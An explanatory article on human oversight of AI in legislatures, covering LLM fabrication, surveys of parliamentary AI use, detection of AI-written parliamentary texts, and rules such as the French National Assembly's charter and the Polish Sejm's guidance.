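# Human oversight and retraining of legislators and their staff when AI is used in policymaking

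## What AI does in a legislature and why people must check it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in a legislature consists of the arrangements that let a named person understand, check, correct or reject what an AI system produces, and that make this person accountable for the result. Legislators and their staff now use AI to search for evidence, summarise documents, compare bills and draft text. A common view is that this is safe and useful only if trained people check the results. People who hold this view also call for reskilling, which means teaching legislators and staff the skills their changed work requires, above all how to judge and correct AI-generated text. Legislatures also pass laws about AI, but that is a different activity with its own literature.

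Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM has learned from large amounts of text and answers by producing a likely continuation, word by word. Its output is whatever it produces for the user, such as a summary, an answer, a draft amendment or a list of sources.

### How an LLM produces text

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), a short guide for policymakers from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, describes how a language model produces an answer. The software splits the user's text into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. The model processes all the tokens together and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one,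 adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because this choice involves chance, the same question can produce two different answers.

Suppose a researcher asks when a committee reported on a bill, and the answer so far reads "The committee reported on 14". The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including "March" and "June". If the training text gave the date many times, the right month will probably get most of the probability. If the training text gave it once or never, the software still picks a month and completes a grammatical sentence. No step in this basic procedure checks the sentence against the committee's records. The false sentence reads as well as the true one because the training text contains an enormous number of examples of how such sentences are written, even if it rarely or never gives the date itself. This kind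 of error is usually called hallucination, or more plainly fabrication, meaning a false statement or invented source that an output presents as fact.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it was known. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. To explain such errors, they imagine using the model to sort valid statements from invalid ones, and prove that its rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting errors. Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, the model can be expected, before any further training, to make up answers for at least a fifth of them. Much of what a legislature looks up,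 such as section numbers, dates of votes and titles of obscure reports, also has little pattern to learn.

Developers train models further after this stage, partly to remove such errors, but the way they score models rewards guessing. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Human raters, whose preferences steer part of the later training, also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

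Researchers disagree about how far fabrication by LLMs can be prevented. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of fabrication across all inputs, but also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. The proof does not establish how often a good model errs on the questions a committee asks. Kalai and colleagues are more hopeful because a model can in principle decline to answer, and they want developers to change how models are scored so that declining no longer loses points. A partial remedy already in use is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents from a database and the LLM composes its answer from them. This gives the model better material but does not guarantee a correct answer, and Kalai and colleagues hold that their analysis also covers systems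 with search and retrieval.

### Four functions of policymaking

Fourie and colleagues treat policymaking as information processing by people who have more information than they can attend to. They divide it into collection, interpretation, synthesis and drafting, and each of these functions has a recognisable counterpart in a legislature.

Collection means gathering information that is relevant, representative and reliable. *Approaching the integration of large language models in the parliamentary workspace* (von Lucke, 2025) describes Parla, a ChatGPT-based assistant with retrieval, which Berlin's state parliament introduced in February 2024. Parla searches the parliamentary database for documents relevant to a written enquiry and summarises their key content for the reply.

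Interpretation is working out what the information means. In December 2024, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI. One of them, *The role of AI in parliaments*, gives the example of comparing a draft bill with existing law to find overlaps and contradictions. It also gives an example of synthesis, which is combining many sources into one balanced account. When a committee receives more public submissions than its clerks can comfortably read, an AI system groups them by theme.

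An aide can ask an LLM to write a first draft of an amendment, and then to draft five hundred more amendments. Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this could feed filibusters, which obstruct a bill through the volume of speeches or documents. The Italian Senate has already faced millions of amendments to a single bill.

A reviewer needs to check each function for different errors. Reading the output more carefully will not reveal a document that a search missed. Only someone who knows both statutes can spot a faulty comparison of them. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still drop the minority view, and one changed word in an amendment can alter its legal effect.

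Errors also pass from one function to the next, and they can enter from outside, so staff who never use an LLM may still receive its output. The Italian news agency AGI's *Il Parlamento australiano è invaso da studi inventati dall'IA* (2026) describes a Guardian Australia investigation into submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries. Some submissions cited nonexistent studies, and some of this material reached committee reports. A submission to an inquiry on domestic violence and suicide attributed an invented reference to Divna Haslam, a clinical psychologist at the University of Queensland, and misrepresented her team's findings. The journalists used software to extract references, compared them with academic databases and then examined the suspicious documents by hand. According to the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News, they identified at least 39 submissions with apparently invented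 references and regard that as an undercount.

### Who works in a legislature

The IPU counts 188 national parliaments with 269 chambers and about 44,000 members. A member is an elected or appointed legislator. Each member or party group has a member's office, made up of political staff who research, write and answer letters. In practice, the politician is their employer. The parliamentary administration is the permanent, non-partisan staff of clerks, researchers, legal drafters, librarians and IT specialists who serve all members but have no authority over them.

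A ministry is simpler than a legislature because it has a chain of command that can act when checking fails. In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy after an internal review confirmed that its list of 67 references contained fictitious sources, as TechCentral's *ANC piles pressure on Malatsi over AI policy fiasco* reported. A month later he told a parliamentary committee that his department had lacked the internal systems to detect them. By then two officials had been suspended, and some committee members feared that they were scapegoats, according to ITWeb's *MPs question minister's handling of revised AI policy*. The minister could order a review, the department could discipline staff, and the committee could question the minister.

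Party leaders can put pressure on members, the chamber can punish some kinds of misconduct, and voters can replace members at the next election, but usually nobody is responsible for reviewing a member's briefing notes before the member relies on them. The administration can offer members a course but usually cannot make them attend. Those who would attend are short of time, which Bar-Siman-Tov names as the chief scarce resource of parliaments with growing workloads. Elections can also remove many trained people at once, because political staff often leave with the politician they worked for. Banning LLMs does not solve the problem either because, as von Lucke observes, members can still reach them online and use them on their own responsibility.

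A secretary-general can instruct clerks, drafters and librarians to check AI output, but members and their offices have to agree to do it. The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* points out that this takes cross-party support, and that parties may disagree on how much AI should be used in parliamentary work, if at all.

### The claim and its three readings

The same IPU guideline calls human scrutiny and control "paramount" and developing AI literacy among members and staff "crucial". In a summary for members, the IPU also describes investment in literacy training as essential. AI literacy is the ability to understand, use and critically judge AI systems and their outputs. It includes catching false citations, but the IPU also wants its training to prepare members to debate AI policy and decide which AI systems their parliament adopts.

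Statements like these can mean that trained human oversight is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that it merely helps, and each reading needs different evidence.

If human oversight is necessary, AI cannot be both safe and useful without it. A single task that a legislature safely leaves unchecked would disprove this as a general claim, so it is more plausible for legal summaries than for scheduling meetings. Whether it holds also depends on what counts as oversight. The IPU distinguishes a human in the loop, who stands between the system and every decision; a human on the loop, who can intervene during development and then monitors the running system; and a human in command, who also considers the system's wider legal, social and ethical effects. It says that putting a human in the loop is not always desirable or feasible where volumes are high. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible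 Generative IUIs* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but gives limited guidance on how to build it. Von Lucke finds that parliaments have so far been explicitly or effectively outside the Act's scope.

The IPU does not promise that human oversight is sufficient, since it also asks for systems that experts can explain and audit. In practice, though, a legislature with trained reviewers can easily assume that it is. In August 2026 a British member of parliament asked what assessment the House of Commons Commission had made of the accuracy of a new AI feature that finds duplicate parliamentary questions. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), explained that the feature lists earlier questions with at least 80 per cent similarity, that the responsible office finds it helpful, and that staff are in any case responsible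 for reviewing the questions. It gave no error rate. That may be good enough for this task, because the stakes are modest and staff still use the older search tools, which can find duplicates that the new feature misses. The same answer about a tool that summarises evidence would be much less reassuring.

The weakest reading is that trained reviewers let fewer bad outputs through than untrained reviewers or no reviewers. This is the easiest reading to test. Researchers can give comparable outputs to people with and without the training and count the errors each group catches. Even if this reading is true, many errors could still get through, and checking could take more time than the AI saves.

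The Australian case casts some doubt on the idea that knowing about AI's errors is enough to prevent them. Some of the people behind the faulty submissions told the Guardian that they had not known AI tools can invent references, while others had known but had not checked enough, Shorouk News reported. Training might have helped those who did not know, but the others needed more time or a stronger reason to check. One submitter, Drilldown Reports, told the newspaper that it had found its errors, but that the false reference remained because the deadline for corrections had passed and a human mistake had kept the right document from being uploaded, according to AGI.

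### Over-reliance and deskilling

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an output that is wrong, or accepting one without checking it enough. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese warns in Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that the speed and polish of the outputs may seduce policymakers. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right, and an organisation that trains its staff only to be suspicious of AI will see more of it.

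Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire one, because a system does the work that would have exercised it. Fourie and colleagues expect that policymakers' individual and institutional abilities may weaken if they leave research, analysis and drafting to LLMs. Von Lucke also lists the erosion of human skills among the threats to parliaments. He drew the list from a workshop with 21 participants, a literature review and exercises with ChatGPT, a process he describes as exploratory. For legislatures, deskilling is so far a reasoned expectation, not a measured effect. It matters to oversight because people need the same skills to check an LLM's work. For example, someone who has never compared two statutes by hand is less likely to notice errors in an LLM's comparison.

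### Why better systems still need checking

LLMs have become good at much of this work. Fourie and colleagues (July 2026) judge that they are perhaps most capable as drafters, able to produce fluent first drafts, restructure unclear text and recast it for different audiences. Bar-Siman-Tov wrote in late 2025 that LLMs were worse than expert human drafters at writing bills, "at least presently", but that may no longer be true of newer models. Legislatures are buying LLM tools as a result. Collins (2026) reported in *'Parliament has not been immune to AI slop'* that in July 2026 the European Parliament was about to introduce its own platform with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral.

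People still need to check AI output when its error rate falls, but they may check it less carefully. At an error rate of one per cent, a briefing with 200 factual statements contains two errors on average, and a reader soon learns to look for them. At a tenth of a per cent, the average falls to one error in every five briefings. A reader who has found nothing wrong in the first four then has some reason to skim the fifth, even though it may contain an error.

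A legislature also needs more from a text than accuracy. Whose interests a bill should favour is a political judgement, and a member has to be able to defend it in public. Even an error-free AI summary of the Australian submissions would have repeated the invented studies. Reviewers have to look for the studies in the journals themselves, because checking with another AI tool may not help. According to AGI, the Guardian found that Google's AI summary sometimes described a false reference as real, and that in some cases both the summary and ChatGPT cited the submission containing the reference as their source.

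## Finding out how AI is already used

Reviewers can only check AI output that they know about, so whoever organises human oversight in a legislature first has to find out who uses AI, with which tools and for what work. Staff usually start using AI before any rules exist, because an aide needs only a web browser. In May 2026, senior officials from 23 parliaments compared their experience at a meeting in Rome. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), a summary of that meeting, describes AI use as often informal and undeclared. It calls the tools that members and staff use without the institution's approval "shadow AI".

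An organiser can ask the institution, ask individuals, or check published texts for signs of AI writing. Researchers and parliamentary bodies have tried all three and got very different results.

### Asking the institution

COSAC is the conference where the EU affairs committees of the national parliaments and the European Parliament meet. COSAC (2026) had received 36 replies to its survey by February 2026, nearly all from single chambers or one-chamber parliaments. Seventeen respondents used commercial or other externally developed AI tools, and twelve had built their own. The Finnish parliament and the European Parliament did both, so 27 of the 36 had at least one tool. Four more were considering AI, and five had no plans to use it.

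In COSAC's survey of parliaments and chambers, eighteen respondents used AI for drafting or summarising documents, sixteen for research and fourteen for translation. Only five used it to analyse legislative proposals. No respondent reported using it to manage letters from citizens, probably because of how the survey was designed. Members' offices largely handle replies to constituents, and the survey had no separate question about those offices. If an assistant drafted replies with ChatGPT, the results would include this only if the official completing the form knew about it and counted it as the parliament's own use.

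A parliament's official account of its AI use can leave out much of what its staff do. France's National Assembly told COSAC about a tool it had built itself and about training for staff. At about the same time, half of 518 deputies' assistants said in an internal survey that they used AI every day, according to Notizie.it's *Come l’intelligenza artificiale sta cambiando il lavoro parlamentare*.

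Accuracy or reliability was a main challenge for 26 of the 33 respondents that answered COSAC's question about risks. Data protection and legal or ethical concerns came next with 22, then budgets with 16. The Czech Chamber of Deputies said it had "serious concerns about the reliability of the responses obtained". These answers describe officials' concerns and do not include error rates. The 24 respondents that reported saving time in drafting or research did not have to supply measurements either. The Danish parliament replied that it did not know the benefits yet because its tools were still new.

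COSAC also asked about training. Of the 36 parliaments and chambers that responded, 18 had trained only staff, seven had trained both staff and members, five were planning training and six had provided none. The answers do not show how many people attended, how long the courses lasted or whether anyone learned to find errors.

None of the six responding chambers without training had adopted an AI tool, but their staff can open ChatGPT as easily as anyone else. An IT department may see no reason to teach people about software that it does not supply. The Croatian parliament trained its staff although it had no plans to use AI. Training staff before adopting a tool is better for human oversight, because untrained staff with no official tool are likely to choose their own.

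The IPU runs a wider survey for its *World e-Parliament Report 2026*. According to the IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page, the report draws on 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries and two supranational parliaments, and the IPU will present the key findings on 2 December 2026. In preliminary data published in July, 88 per cent of parliaments reported using AI. That figure does not distinguish between a parliament that transcribes debates with speech recognition and one whose members draft bills with an LLM.

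In the IPU's *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025), parliaments report separately on institutional use, ad hoc use by members and ad hoc use by staff, and can answer "don't know" to each. These questions are more precise than COSAC's, but the IPU expects that the IT department will often take the lead in completing the form. That department knows which licences it has bought, but can usually only guess what a member does on a private phone.

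### Asking individuals

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves the legislatures of the US states, has surveyed legislative staff about their use of AI. Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* reports the results, which Will Clark of NCSL presented at its 2025 summit. The share of respondents who used generative AI, meaning systems such as LLMs that produce new text or images, rose from 20 per cent in 2024 to 44 per cent a year later. In both years, 16 respondents worked in offices that had an AI policy.

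The 2024 survey had only 79 responses from 40 states, about two per state, so 20 per cent is roughly 16 people. If the 2025 survey was a similar size, chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise to 44 per cent. Self-selection might explain part of it, because people who already use AI have more reason to answer a survey about it. The number of respondents with a policy stayed at 16, but their share may have changed, and two colleagues may have described the same policy. The surveys are good evidence that AI use was spreading faster than rules among the people who replied, but weak evidence of how many state employees use AI.

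Staff may also have reasons not to answer truthfully. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by State Legislatures* (Clark, 2024) listed outright prohibition among the policies offices had adopted, and an employee of such an office who reports using ChatGPT is admitting to breaking a rule. NCSL partly avoided this problem by also asking whether respondents knew of legislators or other staff who used AI. In the early results, staff from at least eight states used it themselves, and staff from at least eight states knew of others who did. The answers about colleagues can't be used to calculate the percentage who use AI, because several respondents may have had the same person in mind, but they revealed specific uses. Some colleagues used ChatGPT for citations, which LLMs are especially prone to fabricate.

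Other people use AI without recognising it. A clerk who accepts a sentence suggested by her word processor, for example, may sincerely believe she has never used AI at work. In NCSL's 2023 survey of legislative IT offices, some offices were considering AI built into other companies' software.

Penta Group, a consultancy, ran a much larger American survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27 per cent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research (42 per cent) and writing or editing statements, memos and reports (40 per cent).

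The gap between 27 and 60 per cent shows how much survey answers depend on the wording of the question. Someone who has an LLM shorten a memo every morning uses AI daily but may still feel that it doesn't influence her views. She may be wrong, since a summary can shape an opinion by leaving things out, and a survey can measure only the influence that people notice.

Penta's respondents worked in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios did not publish separate figures for Congress or describe how Penta recruited respondents, so the results cannot be used to estimate how many congressional staff use AI. Among all respondents, 69 per cent of Republicans used AI daily, compared with 57 per cent of Democrats, while 5 per cent of Republicans and 13 per cent of Democrats did not use it in their daily work at all. A single training course for both parties could easily be too basic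 for some offices and too advanced for others.

### Detecting AI text

Researchers can examine published texts for AI use without relying on anyone's honesty or memory. They need software to do this, because people are poor at recognising LLM writing. Earlier studies cited in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) mostly found that human judges did about as well as guessing at random. The team, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Edinburgh Napier University in Scotland, built two classifiers, programs that sort text into human-written and LLM-generated, one for English and one for Swedish.

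The researchers started with 1,400 texts from each parliament, written between 2014 and 2020, before LLMs were in general use. They had an LLM summarise each text and then, in a new session, write a full text from the summary. This gave them human and artificial texts on the same subjects, which they split into paragraphs. The classifier counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, and gives each a starting weight of

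(A − H) / (A + H)

where A is how often the word or pair occurs in the LLM texts and H how often it occurs in the human ones. A word that occurs 30 times in LLM paragraphs and 10 times in human paragraphs starts at 20/40, or 0.5. A word that occurs only in human paragraphs starts at −1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To judge a new text, the classifier adds up the weights of its words and word pairs, together with a constant, and labels the text as LLM-generated if the total is zero or more.

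On paragraphs that the researchers had held back from training, the English classifier was right 95 per cent of the time and the Swedish one 97 per cent. The English classifier also wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the human paragraphs. That is too many for documents with a dozen paragraphs each, since most documents would have several chances of a false alarm. When they turned to texts from 2021 onwards, the researchers therefore ignored every English paragraph whose total lay between −5 and 5. They counted a text as containing LLM writing if at least one of the remaining paragraphs was flagged. In a separate analysis they classified each text as a whole. These are the results for the UK:

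| Year | Texts with at least one flagged paragraph | Texts flagged as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.35% | 0.13% |
| 2022 | 3.51% | 0.13% |
| 2023 | 4.44% | 0.13% |
| 2024 | 6.09% | 0.29% |
| 2025 | 8.09% | 0.23% |
| 2026 (to 29 April) | 15.45% | 2.12% |

Edinburgh Napier University's press release *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) presents the first column as a rise from 3.5 per cent in 2022 to about 15 per cent in 2026. Its table leaves out 2021, when the classifier flagged 2.35 per cent of texts. Those were almost certainly false positives, human texts mistaken for LLM writing, because ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022. At the same error rate, false positives would account for about two thirds of the 2022 figure.

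The remaining third is probably not LLM writing either. If it all came from December 2022, about one in seven texts from that month would have to contain LLM writing, which is nearly the 2026 level. The percentages also imply about 770 texts a year, so the difference between 2021 and 2022 is about nine texts, which could be due to chance. The 2022 figure is best treated as a second measurement of the error rate.

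The later rise is harder to attribute to classifier error. If the error rate stayed at its 2021 level, about 13 per cent of the 2026 texts contained LLM writing that the classifier could detect. But the error rate may have changed, because the classifier was trained on human writing from no later than 2020, and ministers and subjects have changed since. The 2026 figure also covers only four months and, judging by the percentages, about 330 texts, seven of which were flagged as a whole. The university counts 243 UK texts with AI-assisted content across the entire period, but at the 2021 error rate the classifier would have flagged about 100 texts even if nobody had used an LLM.

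The UK figures are mainly evidence about ministries rather than legislators. The preprint and the press release mostly call the British texts motions, but the researchers took them from the written statements in Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament. Ministers normally make these statements, and their departments normally draft them. One example in the preprint is a government account of an international whaling meeting.

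The Swedish texts are motions by members of parliament, so they are more directly relevant to how a legislature works. The share of motions with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 1.0 per cent in the 2021–2022 session, which ended before ChatGPT appeared, to 9.4 per cent in 2025–2026. The share flagged as a whole rose from 0.03 to 6.5 per cent. This is the study's best evidence of LLM use by members and their staff. In February 2026 the Swedish parliament told COSAC that it was still planning its AI training and had no unit or person responsible for AI.

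Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "language model" and found no disclosures of LLM use. They consider their classifier difficult to fool by swapping words. In their example, an LLM-written paragraph's score fell from 13.6 to 2.9 after seven replacements, including "UK" for "United Kingdom". The lower score is still above zero, but it falls within the range they excluded from their paragraph count. Someone who lightly edits an LLM draft could therefore unintentionally keep it from being counted in the trend.

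A similar exercise for the US Congress found more AI text. For the blog post *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and all bills since January 2023 through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram classified 25 per cent of the documents in the Record as AI-generated in the last three months he examined. The rate varied widely by type of text. About 3 per cent of floor speeches were largely AI-written, against 26 per cent of "extensions of remarks", the written additions in which members congratulate constituents or submit commentary. A high overall percentage can come mostly from ceremonial texts, in which an error does little harm.

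Decker's figures are more provisional than the European ones. His data begin after ChatGPT's release, so he has no earlier texts on which to measure Pangram's false positives. He relies instead on Pangram's reputation for accuracy, and the company gave him a substantial amount of free detection. He calls the post a first pass at a paper. He has already withdrawn one result, that staff carry their AI habits from office to office, after finding an error in his analysis.

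He also concludes that AI has not changed the content or number of bills, and that there is no need yet to worry about the quality of Congress. The second conclusion is too strong. A reader from the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks AI adoption in Congress, replied that the number of bills does not measure oversight of the government, the quality of legislation or casework for constituents.

Detectors can't find AI use that leaves no trace in the wording. If an aide asks an LLM for the arguments against a bill and then writes the speech herself, she has used AI where an omission could matter most, but the text will look human because she wrote it. Detectors also can't show whether anyone checked a flagged paragraph. Even in 2026, about one in eight of the flagged UK texts would be a false positive if the error rate were the same as in 2021, and Suvanto and colleagues cite warnings that detectors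 are biased against people writing in a second language. A parliament can therefore use detection to follow a trend across many documents, but should not use it to accuse a particular author.

### What to ask in an internal survey

An internal survey can obtain what the published ones lack, which is a list of the tasks in which AI output reaches a decision. It needs separate versions for the administration, members' offices and members, because their work differs and because an average would hide the offices with the heaviest use. The AI section of the IPU questionnaire offers a ready list of tasks, from amendment drafting to email management. The questions should concern recent and specific events, since hardly anyone answers "no" to "Do you check AI outputs?" A usable version could be as short as this:

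- Which of these tools did you use for parliamentary work in the past seven days? The list should name AI functions inside word processors, search engines and meeting software.
- For which tasks did you use them?
- Did you use an official account, a free private one or one that you or your office paid for?
- Did you enter unpublished documents or personal data?
- Think of the last AI output that you used. Did it stay in your own notes, or did it go to a member, a committee or the public?
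- What did you compare that output with, and how many minutes did it take?
- What was the last error you found in an AI output, and whom did you tell?
- Do you know of colleagues who use AI for work that this survey has not mentioned?
- What do you need that the official tools do not do?

The answers about the last output are the most useful for planning. If 40 drafters use AI to tidy their own notes and three use it to compare statutes for a committee, those three need attention first. The final question matters because the IPU meeting concluded that people turn to unapproved tools when the official ones do not meet their needs.

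People will answer the survey honestly only if it is safe to do so. It should therefore be anonymous, and its organisers should promise in writing that nobody will use the answers for discipline. They should not publish results for groups so small that readers could identify someone. To reach members' offices, the administration should ask all party groups to support the survey jointly, or have a university collect the answers. The administration can partly check the answers against purchase records, which show subscriptions that members have charged to their allowances but not free accounts.

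The organisers should also report how many people did not reply. Suppose 120 of 400 employees answer and 60 of them use AI every week. The reported share would be 50 per cent, but the true share could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if none of the other 280 use it weekly, to 85 per cent, if all of them do. Telephoning a random sample of non-respondents would narrow that range more cheaply than sending the whole survey again.

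## Deciding what AI may be used for and who answers for the result

Once a legislature knows where its members and staff use AI, it has to decide which uses to allow and on what conditions. Many chambers are still working on this. In February 2026, seven of the 33 parliaments and chambers that described their difficulties to COSAC named the lack of a formal AI policy, or trouble adopting one, as a main challenge. The Spanish parliament's guidelines were awaiting final approval, and Hungarian officials were drafting theirs.

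### What the rules have to settle

Rules on AI have to settle which tasks people may use it for, what information they may give it, and which tools they may choose. They also have to settle what checks people must make, whom they must tell, and who answers for the result.

Decisions about what AI may be used for and who answers for the result depend on one another. A clerk can have ChatGPT summarise a published report without disclosing anything confidential, but summarising an unpublished draft sends its text to a company's servers. Using a system on the parliament's own servers avoids this but doesn't make the summary more accurate, so the clerk still has to check it. If the rules require "human verification" without saying who must do it, an aide and the committee clerk may each leave the checking to the other.

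*Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze, 2024) contains 40 guidelines from a working group of 22 experts in 16 countries. Ten concern ethics and nine concern privacy and security, while the rest cover system design, governance, training and the distant prospect of artificial general intelligence. The group intended each parliament to draw on them in writing its own rules. A clerk cannot work out from a principle such as "human oversight" whether she may paste a draft agenda into ChatGPT.

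### Prohibition, open permission and graded permission

A ban is easy to announce, and it can be sensible when nobody knows what a tool does with the data. The European Parliament temporarily switched off the AI features on official laptops and tablets because its IT services could not guarantee where the data might end up, as Computing reported in *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*.

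An institution can enforce a ban on AI tools only on the devices it controls. When the French National Assembly surveyed deputies and their assistants, 38 per cent of respondents said that they used AI on their phones and 61 per cent that they used tools without a subscription, according to a report for its working group on AI, Assemblée nationale (2026). A ban also makes oversight harder, because an employee who has broken it is unlikely to report errors in the output or ask a colleague to check it.

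Open permission avoids this problem, costs the administration little and lets people try AI on the tasks they know best. It also suits members, who do not take instructions from the administration. But it relies on users to weigh the risks when they are in a hurry. Of the 250 people who answered the French survey's question about precautions, 44 per cent mentioned confidentiality or data protection. Yet one user told interviewers that keeping confidential information out of AI tools was "theory", and that efficiency came first once the work had begun. The interviewers also heard that some people forward parliamentary email to outside accounts so that AI tools can analyse it. The report, by two deputies, calls this a grave security risk.

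Graded permission sets stricter conditions where an error or a leak would do more harm. Québec's National Assembly applies this approach to each system individually under its *Politique favorisant une utilisation responsable de l’intelligence artificielle* (2024). The policy requires details of each system, including the intended users, the type of data, the expected benefits, and the safeguards for confidentiality and reliability. For systems the Assembly builds itself, the required details also include the points at which people validate the results.

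A review of each system does not help much with a general chatbot, which may polish a greeting in the morning and compare two statutes in the afternoon. For everyday work it makes more sense to grade the tasks. A committee secretariat could start with something like this:

| Task | Information | Tool | Check before use | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a published notice | Public | Any | The author rereads it | The author |
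| Summarising published submissions for a committee | Public | Any that the administration has approved | A second clerk compares the summary with the submissions | The clerk in charge of the inquiry |
| Comparing an unpublished bill with existing law | Confidential | Only on the parliament's own servers | A lawyer reads both texts | The lawyer |
| Choosing witnesses for a hearing | Public | AI may suggest names but not choose | Members discuss the list | The committee chair |

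Graded permission requires someone to sort the tasks, and people who want to finish early have a reason to pick a lenient grade. The grade should also depend on where the output goes. If a researcher's private summary ends up in a committee briefing, it needs the check for a briefing. Graded permission is still probably the best choice for most legislatures, with outright bans kept for narrow cases such as putting confidential documents into public chatbots.

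### The French National Assembly's charter

The administration of the French National Assembly wrote its rules after finding out what its staff were doing. Its 2025 survey found that 41 per cent of administrative staff used AI tools, mostly by opening ChatGPT weekly, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026). Many wanted to know what they were allowed to do, and above all how to tell public from non-public information. The Assembly's President and its Bureau, the group of deputies that oversees how the chamber is run, then approved a charter with four rules:

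- Staff may enter only publicly available information into cloud-based AI tools, which run on other organisations' servers.
- For internal or confidential information, they must use secure systems on the Assembly's own premises.
- A person must verify all AI-assisted work before anyone uses it.
- Staff must tell members when they have used AI.

A clerk can usually apply the first two rules without knowing how an LLM works. For example, the recording of a closed committee hearing is not public, so the Assembly transcribes it on its own servers. These rules are harder to apply when someone analyses several sources together, and French users told interviewers that they struggle to keep internal and public data apart. Anyone may enter a published statute into ChatGPT, but ChatGPT can still misstate it, so the third rule has to cover public material too.

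Aurélie Zoude-Le Berre, a senior official at the Assembly, said that hesitant staff felt more at ease once they had clear guidance, and that some became more willing to take training. This is one official's impression and is not backed by figures on errors or leaks before and after the charter.

The charter covers the administration, while deputies and their assistants have a booklet of advice from the Assemblée nationale's IT department, *Conseils pour l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2026). The department reminds users that they remain responsible for checking and reusing whatever an AI tool produces. Someone who asks a legal question should check that the answer comes from French law, not the law of another French-speaking country, and that the cited articles exist and are in force. The department also advises people to look for an alternative to AI when they cannot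 evaluate the result. Under that advice, an assistant who knows no tax law would ask an LLM to interpret a tax bill only if someone who knows tax law were going to check the answer.

Deputies' offices use AI heavily, so it matters that they have only advice on how to use it. In March 2026 the Assembly sent a questionnaire to 2,600 deputies and assistants and received 518 replies, of which 425 were usable. (Notizie.it had described all 518 respondents as assistants.) Of the usable replies, 85.4 per cent came from people who use AI. The Assemblée nationale adds that nearly 50 per cent used it daily and 38 per cent weekly. These add up to about 88 per cent, more than the share who use AI at all, so they are probably percentages of users, which would mean that about 43 per cent of respondents used AI every day.

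In May 2026 the Assembly had not yet developed its own text-generating tool, so an office that wanted to summarize a confidential file safely had to do it by hand or run a weaker model on its own computer.

### The Polish Sejm's worked examples

The Chancellery of the Sejm, the administration of Poland's lower house, adopted its "Rules for the Use of Artificial Intelligence" on 14 November 2025. According to COSAC, the rules bind employees in all work for the Chancellery, whether a tool is part of their office software, comes from an outside supplier, builds on open-source software or is the Chancellery's own. They therefore also cover AI that people use without noticing, such as a word processor's suggestions.

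An annex called "Guidance and Examples" explains which uses are permissible, which are not, and what risks employees should consider. Examples are valuable because most mistakes happen when someone applies a sensible rule to a case that its authors did not have in mind. Zoude-Le Berre likewise found specific scenarios more persuasive than abstract principles. A secretariat writing its own annex might include cases like these:

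- A clerk may ask a public chatbot to shorten a published committee report if she compares the result with the report. She may not enter the draft report, even without names, because the committee has not yet agreed on its conclusions.
- A researcher may ask an LLM for studies on rent control, but she may cite only those that she has opened and read.
- A drafter may ask for three clearer versions of a clause. He must then compare the one he chooses with the original, since a change from "may" to "shall" turns a power into a duty.

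Staff can misuse a list of examples by treating anything it omits as allowed, so someone needs to decide new cases and add them to the list. In February 2026 the Sejm was still considering whether to designate people responsible for AI.

The Polish rules bind employees but not deputies, and other administrations make the same distinction. The charter shared by the Belgian Senate and House applies to the two chambers' services, and Québec's policy covers administrative staff, partners and suppliers. Such rules are the easiest to adopt, but they do not cover legislators, who table the amendments.

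### The European Parliament's unfinished guidelines

The European Parliament has had AI guidelines for its staff since April 2024. Staff must mark content they produce with AI's help as "AI-assisted" and may not enter sensitive information into public AI tools, according to tportal's *AI halucinacije i izmišljeni zakoni brinu Bruxelles*. Members do not have to disclose whether an LLM wrote their speeches, questions or amendments.

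In early July 2026, at a meeting of committee chairs, several participants warned that members and assistants increasingly used AI for such texts. They had noticed more amendments needing translation, a style typical of LLMs, and occasional references to nonexistent laws. The first two signs are weak evidence of AI use, since a member can write a stilted amendment without help. References to nonexistent laws are stronger evidence, and they are errors no matter who wrote the text. The chairs asked Alessandro Chiocchetti, the secretary-general who heads the administration, for guidelines.

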